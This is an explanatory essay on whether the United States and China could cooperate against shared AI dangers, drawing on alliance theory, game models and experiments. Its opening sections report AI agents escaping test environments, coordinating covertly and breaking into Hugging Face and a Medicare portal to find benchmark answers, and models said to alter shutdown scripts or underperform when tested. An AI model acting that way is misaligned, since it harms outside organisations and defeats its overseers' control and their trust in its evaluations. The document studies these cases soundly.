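# Alliances Between States Against a Shared AI Threat

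## What is the shared AI threat, and what would an alliance against it do?

An alliance against a shared AI threat would be a commitment between states to help one another when an AI system, or someone misusing one, endangers them all. The idea matters most for the United States and China, whose companies lead the development of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and whose governments compete over chips, trade and military power. The two countries are not allies, but in 2026 officials on both sides described some of the same dangers in similar words, and AI systems broke into real computer networks without being told to. Whether any of this could lead rivals to protect one another depends first on what the danger is and how much of it they share.

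### Three dangers, two of them shared

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), an account of three American policy specialists' trip to Shanghai and Beijing, describes it as the risk that systems become too autonomous and too capable for people to oversee. In misuse by non-state actors, the system does what its user wants, but the user is a criminal or terrorist who wants, for example, to shut down a hospital network or design a pathogen. States can also use AI against each other, for instance to break into a rival's power grid.

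Loss of control and misuse by non-state actors are shared threats because no government gains from them. An AI agent that spreads through commercial software, or a virus that spreads through airports, harms Americans and Chinese alike, wherever it started. But when one state uses AI to attack another, the attacker gains at the victim's expense. Rivals can still agree to limit such attacks, but, as in arms control, each would be promising to restrain itself, not to help defend the other.

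Even shared dangers do not threaten every state equally. A government may tolerate a criminal group while its victims live abroad, so misuse is a common concern only when the criminals could just as easily attack at home. Published lists of common risks tend to overlook such distinctions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security-policy centre, lists four: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict. As evidence of cyber escalation, it cites hostile states' existing use of frontier models to automate attacks, but two governments can both fear such attacks while preparing to use them against each other.

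It can also be hard for a country harmed by AI to tell these dangers apart. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An accident, a criminal or the American government could each cause such damage, and China might not know for some time which was responsible.

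### The break-ins of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, illustrate loss of control. Both involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using the internet.

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. By then it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI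 says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In August, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation that revealed the full scale of the intrusion. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) collects these figures and includes the investigators' warning that their automated analysis may overstate how far the agents coordinated. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and writes that she had expected a few separate escapes, or several helpers launched by a single agent.

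Fortune (2026) reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' motive is reassuring, but OpenAI's supervision of them is much less so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and that its agents had also reached other companies' systems.

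The other incident happened earlier but became public later. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The direct harm was small. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

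The delay alarmed the Australian government more. Documents tabled in parliament in November, and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. The company emailed the Australian agency in charge of Medicare on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days. The government announced the breach on 24 September. It has since set up a taskforce and plans to create a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

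These cases only partly meet the definition of loss of control. The agents did things that OpenAI did not intend, which meets half of it. The other half, that operators cannot reliably correct or stop the system, held only for a while. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents in time, but Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and no agent is known to have survived outside. Neither case comes close to a system that resists all attempts to shut it down. The incidents do show that an AI system can cross from a company's test environment into a foreign government's computers without anyone ordering it to, and that the company may take weeks to find out. The problem is not confined to American models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports.

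### What the two governments say they fear

China's official warnings about losing control of AI have changed with the evidence. A safety framework of September 2024, drawn up under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, treated loss of control as a future scenario and could not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in machine intelligence. In the third version, published on 14 September 2026, much of the material on loss of control concerns behaviour that people have already observed.

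TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, lists risks that come from models themselves in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). These include gaining system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no company, but the last item closely fits the Hugging Face case. The committee also warns that AI enables people with little skill to mount cyberattacks, and that agents with a legitimate task may start attacks on their own, in severe cases causing widespread incidents with no warning. In the preface, it asks whether AI that improves itself could outrun human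 foresight and control.

The same document lists, among the risks to computing infrastructure, the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software. This must refer mainly to the United States. China's list of AI dangers therefore includes both a threat it shares with the United States and one it believes the United States poses.

China's political leaders have expressed similar concerns. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that in September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, urged safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Guo wanted the United Nations to take the main role, which is quite different from a pact between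 two powers.

The American record is thinner and relies heavily on statements by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In May, he said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, a remark that GCSP cites. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that around the September talks Bessent named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including cyber threats, as topics for the two sides to discuss. Kelly and colleagues, citing a newspaper profile of Bessent, add that the administration continuously monitors AI risks from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. A June 2026 executive order takes a milder step in the same direction by directing federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release, mainly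 to look for cybersecurity dangers.

The overlap is limited evidence of shared concern. China's framework is guidance without legal force, as Zhao points out, and the American scheme is voluntary. Officials also have reasons other than fear to talk about shared dangers, such as looking responsible before a summit. Still, both governments have named loss of control and misuse by outsiders as dangers, and the Chinese committee did so in a technical document for its own industry, where it had less to gain from diplomatic posturing.

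### Alliance, coalition, risk-reduction arrangement

An alliance is a commitment between states to help one another against a specified threat. If an attack disables one member's hospitals, for example, the others must assist it. A risk-reduction arrangement is a limited agreement between rivals, such as a hotline or a rule about notifying each other of accidents, and it carries no duty to help. The mechanism that the United States proposed to China in September 2026, for notification of certain AI-related security incidents, is an arrangement of this kind. It would not require a state that receives a warning to act on it.

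A coalition is a group of states that cooperate on a threat while leaving others out, often a main rival. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, acts as a coalition when its cyber agencies issue joint advice on AI-enabled attacks. Coalition members may or may not also be allies. Discussions of "cooperation on AI" often confuse these meanings, so an agreement on a warning channel can be mistaken for a promise of mutual defence.

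### What protecting systems would involve

The least demanding task is **warning**. One government tells another that a dangerous agent is loose, that someone has stolen a model or that an attack is under way. The Medicare case shows that warnings could be much faster. OpenAI had a record of the break-in at least 29 days before it emailed Australia. New York's AI safety law requires reports within about 72 hours, and GCSP suggests the same limit internationally. Governments can also warn each other before anything has gone wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to predict crises, so that analysts could watch for early signs of a loss of control.

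**Repairing software flaws** helps against both runaway agents and criminals, since both exploit the same ones. Attackers with AI need less time to exploit a newly published flaw, so the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to patch faster and to deal with old, unsupported systems, according to Cyber Daily. The Medicare portal was itself a legacy system. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cybersecurity and signals-intelligence agency, tells company boards to accept that quick repairs may briefly take internet services offline. The useful thing for states to share would be flaws that the other side has not yet found, but a rival could use that information to attack as well as to defend.

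**Securing models against theft** means guarding their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. Rival states have a common interest in keeping weights from terrorists, but each also wants to keep its own from the other. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for measures against weight theft and a block on chip sales to China as part of a plan to preserve the American lead. Security against theft doesn't restrict access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Chinese companies in particular have promoted. Once others have copies, the developer can do little to withdraw them.

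**Joint testing** would let governments examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, or at least compare methods and results, before the models are released to the public. The British institute's work with Kimi K3 shows that a state body can already learn something important about a model from another country. But the behaviours on the Chinese list make testing harder. If a model can detect a test and underperform in it, a rival laboratory's finding of no dangerous abilities is less reliable, even if the rival is honest.

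**Help during an attack** is the most demanding form of cooperation. It could mean sending specialists, sharing logs, cutting off the computers from which an agent operates, or lending tools. Something like lending tools happened by accident in July. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. No government had to agree before a Chinese model could help an American company investigate an attack by another American company's agents.

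States can carry out the other four tasks under a risk-reduction arrangement or by acting in parallel. Only a duty to help during an attack would turn their cooperation into an alliance. That duty would also expose the most information, because a foreign team that helps defend a network sees how the network works.

### A threat from the members' own laboratories

Alliances usually face a hostile state, with territory, forces and a government that the allies can watch, deter or fight together. Loss of control over AI doesn't present them with an enemy of this kind. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from a company in the leading AI power, during ordinary research and testing, and a Chinese model has shown a similar ability to get past its barriers. Misuse by non-state actors also often starts with a model built in one of these countries, since a terrorist group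 is far more likely to steal, download or rent a frontier model than to build one.

This changes what the members of an alliance would owe each other. States allied against an invader promise to combine their strength. When the threat is an AI system that could escape from either country's laboratories, a more valuable promise is to test and contain one's own models and to report quickly when containment fails. That promise is difficult to keep because an honest report of an escape also reveals to the rival how capable the model is and how poorly its developer guarded it. It is also difficult to enforce because the developers are mostly private companies, and a government can't pass on what they haven't told it. Even a close partnership doesn't guarantee that a government will be told. Australia is a treaty ally of the United States, but the agency that runs Australia's Medicare learned of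 the break-in from a company's email to an inbox for public tips.

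## When does a common threat make rivals cooperate?

Rival states sometimes join forces because they fear a third party more than they fear each other. Stephen Walt developed this idea into balance-of-threat theory in a 1985 article and later in *The origins of alliances*. He argued that states combine against the most threatening power, whereas earlier theorists thought they combine against the strongest. He traced threat to four sources: a state's overall power (its population, wealth and armed forces), its nearness, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This would explain why Western Europe sided with the United States after 1945, although the United States was the stronger superpower. The Soviet Union was closer, had large armies positioned to advance, and looked more hostile.

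### The alliances of 1941 and 1972

In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany, and that winter it attacked Finland, which further lowered its standing in the United States. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. By November, a month before the United States entered the war, Washington had extended Lend-Lease, its military supply programme, to Moscow, and it eventually sent supplies worth about 11 billion dollars. Neither government had come to like the other's political system, but Germany had overrun most of Europe, its submarines were sinking ships in the Atlantic, and it was now a greater danger to both countries than they were to each other.

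The partners still kept dangerous technology from each other. The United States and Britain hid their atomic bomb project from Moscow, and Soviet spies stole its secrets while the alliance lasted. The Soviet Union also stayed neutral in the war against Japan until August 1945. After Germany surrendered, little held the partners together, and within about two years they were the main opponents in the Cold War. Walt's theory explains why this alliance began and ended, but it explains less about how the allies fought one threat together while competing over the next.

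The American opening to China began from even greater hostility. The two countries had fought each other in Korea and had no diplomatic relations. In March 1969, however, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, and Moscow massed divisions along the border. China moved towards the United States, which was the stronger superpower but was far away and had begun to withdraw from Vietnam. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. In their joint communiqué, the two sides opposed any country's attempt to dominate the Asia-Pacific region and set out their disagreement over Taiwan in separate statements. Neither side promised to help the other, so the communiqué created an understanding rather than an alliance. The most practical cooperation came years later, when China let the United States equip listening stations on Chinese soil to monitor Soviet missile tests.

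These two cases are famous because the rivals did cooperate, which makes them poor evidence of how often a common threat has this effect. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Germany, and they spent months negotiating an alliance. The talks failed, partly because neither side trusted the other to fight, and Stalin signed a pact with Germany instead.

Statistics can correct for some of this selection. In the 1990s, the political scientist D. Scott Bennett studied many long-running rivalries together, using models that estimate how likely a rivalry is to end at a given time if it has lasted until then. He found that rivalries were more likely to end when both sides faced a common external threat. This supports Walt, although an association across many cases doesn't guarantee that any particular rivalry will end. Rivals may also stop fighting without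 forming an alliance, and the external threats in such research are other states rather than AI.

### A common foe that is not a state

Shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman compared the present with 1972. His column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026), describes the two countries' common foe as a spreading disorder that could destabilise both. He sees AI as the most urgent part of this disorder because he thinks "two guys in a cave" with a laptop, the latest models and a satellite link could attack any society's critical infrastructure. He also includes climate change, pandemics and the spread of nuclear weapons. He concludes that the two powers must compete and collaborate at the same time, starting with guardrails against malicious uses of AI.

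Friedman has some support from James Fearon, a political scientist who is otherwise sceptical of dramatic claims about AI. Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most important tasks. He doubts that AGI would let one great power defeat another that has nuclear weapons. He thinks the main danger is that individuals and small groups could use it to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to turn societies against themselves.

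Cooperation against a shared AI threat protects states differently than it did in 1972. Nixon's visit to China had an effect before the two countries had done anything practical together, because Soviet leaders now had to reckon with two opponents instead of one. Partners gain little from appearing united against a runaway AI agent, which a show of unity doesn't deter, or against a small group in hiding, which it probably doesn't deter either. They have to repair software, guard models and pass on warnings, and those tasks expose information that a joint statement would not.

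Walt's four sources of threat also fit AI badly. He drew much of his evidence from alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where the threats came from governments with territory and armies. Distance matters little on the internet, because an attacker can reach far countries as easily as near ones. The ability to attack does carry over, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Intentions are harder to judge, since the agents behind it were seeking test answers and did harm in the process. Overall power is the strangest of the four, because some of the threat's strength comes from the would-be allies' own laboratories.

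Walt expects states to ally against whatever threatens them most, and for Washington and Beijing that may still be each other. China's safety framework, for instance, counts export controls among the dangers of AI. On a strict reading, Walt's theory predicts an alliance only once both governments fear loss of control or terrorism more than they fear each other, and predicts that cooperation will fade as soon as that order reverses.

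Russia and the United States cooperated similarly after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001. Moscow shared intelligence and accepted American bases in Central Asia, a region it regarded as its own sphere of influence. By 2005, Russia, China and their Central Asian partners were asking the coalition to set a date for leaving. The cooperation had weakened while al-Qaeda still existed, whereas the alliance against Germany had lasted until Germany's defeat in 1945. One case can't establish a rule, but a non-state threat may well not remain a great power's top priority for long.

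### Who gains more?

A shared fear may also fail to produce cooperation because each side worries about how the benefits will be divided. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this worry in 1988 as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from an agreement, W is what its partner gains, and U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for the difference between the two gains. The coefficient k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. It is close to zero between friends and higher between countries that might one day fight.

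Suppose that a joint effort to repair software flaws would be worth 6 to the United States and 10 to China, and that Washington subtracts k times the difference from its own gain. If k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 to Washington, which accepts. The value falls to zero if k is 1.5. If k is 2, the value is −2, and Washington rejects the agreement even though it would make American networks safer.

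Under the same formula, a severe common danger can still bring rivals together. If an agreement prevents a disaster in which the United States would have lost 60 and China 64, the gap is again 4, but Washington would refuse only if k exceeded 15. If both would gain the same amount, k has no effect. Rivals should therefore find it easier to cooperate where the benefits are large and roughly equal, as with a warning about an agent that is attacking both of them, than where one side would learn much more than the other.

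Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter greatly only under special conditions, above all when there are just two states. With more states, a country that refuses to deal with one rival may fall behind others that do cooperate, and a gap with any one partner matters less because the country has several competitors to watch. This is a good argument about trade, but it is least useful for the most important case here, the United States and China. If Washington and Beijing see frontier AI as a two-way contest, Snidal's reasoning implies that relative gains will weigh heavily. His reply is stronger if they also expect European, Indian or Gulf developers to matter.

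### A game with illustrative numbers

Grieco's formula applies to agreements with known benefits. When states decide how fast to develop frontier models, they must also consider a disaster that may never happen. A simple two-state game shows how the size of that risk can change what rivals want. The numbers in the game are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Each state chooses either to race or to show restraint, which means holding back riskier development until it is safer. Restraint involves no promise to help the other side. If both show restraint, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 20 and the other loses 20. If both race, neither gets ahead, so neither gains. Each state loses 200 if there is a catastrophe, wherever it begins. The probability of a catastrophe is p if one state races and p + 0.05 if both do.

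With p at 0.05, a state that races alone can expect a payoff of 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 10, and a rival that holds back can expect −20 − 0.05 × 200 = −30. If both race, each can expect −0.10 × 200 = −20. The table lists state A's payoff first.

| p = 0.05 | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −30 | −20, −20 |

State A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gives A 10 rather than 0 if B holds back, and −20 rather than −30 if B races too. The same holds for B, so both race and end up with −20 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint does little to prevent this outcome, since each side would break the promise even if it were sure that the other would keep it.

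If p is 0.15, a state that races alone can expect 20 − 30 = −10, and its restrained rival can expect −20 − 30 = −50. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 0.20 and each can expect −40.

| p = 0.15 | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 0, 0 | −50, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −50 | −40, −40 |

Each state now does best by matching the other's choice. If the other shows restraint, restraint yields 0 and racing yields −10. If the other races, racing still yields more than restraint, −40 compared with −50. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others. Some writers call it a trust dilemma.

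If A believes that B will show restraint with probability q, A's restraint is worth −50(1 − q) and racing is worth −10q − 40(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0.5, so restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to reciprocate. This threshold falls as the danger rises, to about 33 per cent at p = 0.20 and 20 per cent at p = 0.30. Just above p = 0.10, where the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, a state would need to be almost certain that its rival would show restraint.

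Disagreement about the danger can be enough to prevent restraint. If A puts the danger, p, at 0.15 and B puts it at 0.05, B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint. Alarming evidence therefore changes little if it convinces only one government. Laboratory experiments show that people do not always follow such calculations, but the example explains why a government might want its rival to be frightened too.

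In this game, racing is always the best response to a rival's racing because the second racer adds only 0.05 to the probability of catastrophe. The added risk lowers its expected payoff by 10, while racing saves it from a loss of 20. If the second racer added more than 0.10, a state that believed in the danger would hold back even while its rival raced. A state's choice therefore depends heavily on whether most of the danger comes from the first reckless developer or whether each additional one adds much more.

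Cooperation to protect systems can also make restraint harder to keep up. Suppose that p is 0.15 and that shared defences halve the damage of a catastrophe to 100. A lone racer can now expect 20 − 15 = 5, which is more than it gets from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The defences still help if both states race, since each then expects −20 instead of −40.

### What the published models assume

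*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, uses a model very close to this game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c. A country that accelerates alone therefore improves its expected result by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the stag hunt. With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.3, the gain is 12, so a c of 10 leads to a race and a c of 15 makes restraint possible.

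The conclusion depends on how the reward for being first compares with the shared harm, and on both countries seeing the two in the same way. Abraham and colleagues assume that they do, and that speed increases the danger. They also examine what happens when countries choose repeatedly until someone develops AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. This threat can sustain restraint if each country notices when the other speeds up, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and both countries earn more in the meantime from careful development than they would if both accelerated. The last condition may be hard to meet because AI companies currently have strong commercial reasons to release more capable models quickly.

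The United States and China are not equal in AI, though treating countries as equals is a convenient assumption. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one country lead. They examine when pausing the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would serve each country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They also vary the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

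If losing control of AI would do enough damage, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. If the damage would be smaller, they may face a stag hunt, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to, or a race that neither will leave. The race is most likely when they are nearly level, since a small sprint could then decide who wins. When one country is comfortably ahead, it may pause for fear of catastrophe while the country behind sees its chance and races, an outcome that doesn't occur when the two are evenly matched. China would therefore not necessarily pause if the United States did. Uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed makes pausing more attractive to both sides.

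Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for such a pause looks limited now, but they think it is growing as people worry more about losing control. Their evidence is mostly open letters by researchers and opinion polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That poll was run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for this position and employs two of the paper's seven authors, although a Reuters/Ipsos poll had a similar result. The model requires governments to change their minds, and public worry, even if the polls measure it correctly, is only one influence on them.

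#### What the winner gets

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premise of those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, which is that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. They also assume that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that a race would still be self-defeating. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its own developer if it escaped control. And a government that did keep control would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive. Each country should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects the other to.

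This is a strong reply to anyone who believes in a decisive advantage, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability of losing control. A government could accept that the loss would be enormous and still race if it thought the probability tiny, since the expected loss in the game is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Katzke and Futerman do give a reason to expect a high probability. They argue that only a very sudden jump in ability could provide a decisive advantage, and that theory suggests control would be hardest to keep during such a jump.

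Fearon's scepticism about the military value of AGI weakens both sides' arguments in that debate. He doubts that AI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them, and nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. If he is right, the winner of a race gains much less than advocates of racing think, and the rival has less reason to start a preventive war. In the same collection, however, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of a disarming attack could still lead them to strike first.

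Four sets of payoffs are enough to follow most of the reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The first set represents the view the paper opposes, and each later set changes one number from the set before. The numbers represent only how a country would rank the outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Race alone | Both show restraint | Both race | Restraint while the rival races |
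|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race brings several catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first change makes a race more harmful but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. The second reduces the prize, on the grounds that a rival could steal or copy the leading model, or sabotage the project, before the leader got far enough ahead. Even then, racing works out as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the last change produces a stag hunt, and it rests on the claim that cooperating countries could also develop safety techniques together, prevent misuse and lower the risk of war. Someone who doubts that rivals can do these things would stop at the third row, where a country still gains nothing by holding back.

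Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, since they think that case is unrealistic. Their payoffs favour racing there, but they note that these numbers do not reflect that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

#### What else a rival can do

A country that has fallen behind may try to damage the leader's project instead of speeding up its own. Root (2026) models this option for the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each addition makes the rivalry more dangerous. In Abraham and colleagues'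 model, by contrast, repeated play can help countries hold back.

Conditions for cooperation appear in Root's analysis only when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and systems with aims their makers did not intend. The cooperation he considers is non-proliferation, which would keep others from getting the technology. His pessimistic results depend on sabotage being a useful option, and his more hopeful one depends on common dangers growing large enough to outweigh the benefit of sabotage. The same growth in common dangers moves the worked game from its first table to its second.

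In all these models, governments must estimate what their rival will do, and they can be wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They think it would be a mistake for the United States to risk losing a race, provoking a war or losing control of AI when its rival may not be racing. Their argument assumes that American restraint could still prevent a race, and it would be much weaker if China had already committed to one.

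The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to modest government investment in the most advanced systems and to the many frontier models that anyone could download, neither of which they would expect in a real race. But open models are a fairly weak sign, since a company that is behind may publish its models to win users. Roussel and colleagues cite a counterexample, Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a path to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Although this is a company's plan, an American official could easily treat it as the government's.

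Chinese officials face the same problem in judging the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government that cannot measure its rival's progress may have to rely on such statements, and this one would hardly persuade Beijing that Washington is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back.

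## How do people act under a shared danger in experiments and simulated AI crises?

Game theory can show when restraint would be worthwhile, but not whether people would trust one another enough to try it. Laboratory experiments test this by giving volunteers real money, most of which they may lose unless their group pays to prevent a disaster. Researchers designed most of these experiments to study climate change, but governments racing to develop AI face a similar choice, since each would rather someone else paid for safety. Simulated crises, in which officials and analysts advise an imaginary president, deal more directly with AI but are much less exact.

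### Paying to prevent a disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known of these experiments. Thirty groups of six students played for ten rounds. Each student began with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, the chance that they would lose everything they had left was 90 per cent for ten of the groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest. The students couldn't talk to each other, but after every round they saw what each player had paid.

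A student who paid a fair share would have €20 left if the group succeeded. The table shows how much a student would keep on average if nobody paid.

| Probability of loss | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, prevention cost more than it was worth, and no group reached the target. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying were worth the same, and one group succeeded. Greater danger therefore made people cooperate more, but half of the groups failed even at 90 per cent, when paying a fair share in a successful group was worth five times as much as paying nothing. A fund that fell short of €120 gave no protection, so players who doubted the others had a reason to stop paying, as in a stag hunt.

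Prevention was also expensive in this game, costing half of what the students could lose. If slowing AI development meant giving up a much smaller share of what a catastrophe would destroy, even a 10 per cent risk could justify it. The experiment is better evidence of how hard coordination is than of how frightened governments would have to be to act.

### An unknown threshold

Governments may not know how much damage a loss of control over AI would do, or how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared these two kinds of uncertainty in a 2012 experiment. Groups cooperated about as well when the damage was uncertain as when they knew it exactly, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold for disaster.

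Their next experiment, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), measured how much of this uncertainty people can tolerate. In Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they couldn't spend. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each group member. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that 150 chips would be enough. For the others, a computer drew the required number from a range around 150 after they had made their choices.

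A short calculation predicts when cooperation should fail. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. Suppose that the other players are buying their share of the chips needed for complete safety, and that the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide. One more chip then lowers the probability of disaster by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros to the buyer. A self-interested player should buy it only if

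15/R ≥ 0.95, that is, if R is at most 15.8.

If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the range is 10 chips wide and contributing a chip is worth €1.50. If it lies between 140 and 160, the range is 20 chips wide and contributing a chip is worth only €0.75, so the player does better by keeping the money. Every player has the same reason to keep it, so the group faces a prisoner's dilemma.

| Threshold | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
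|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

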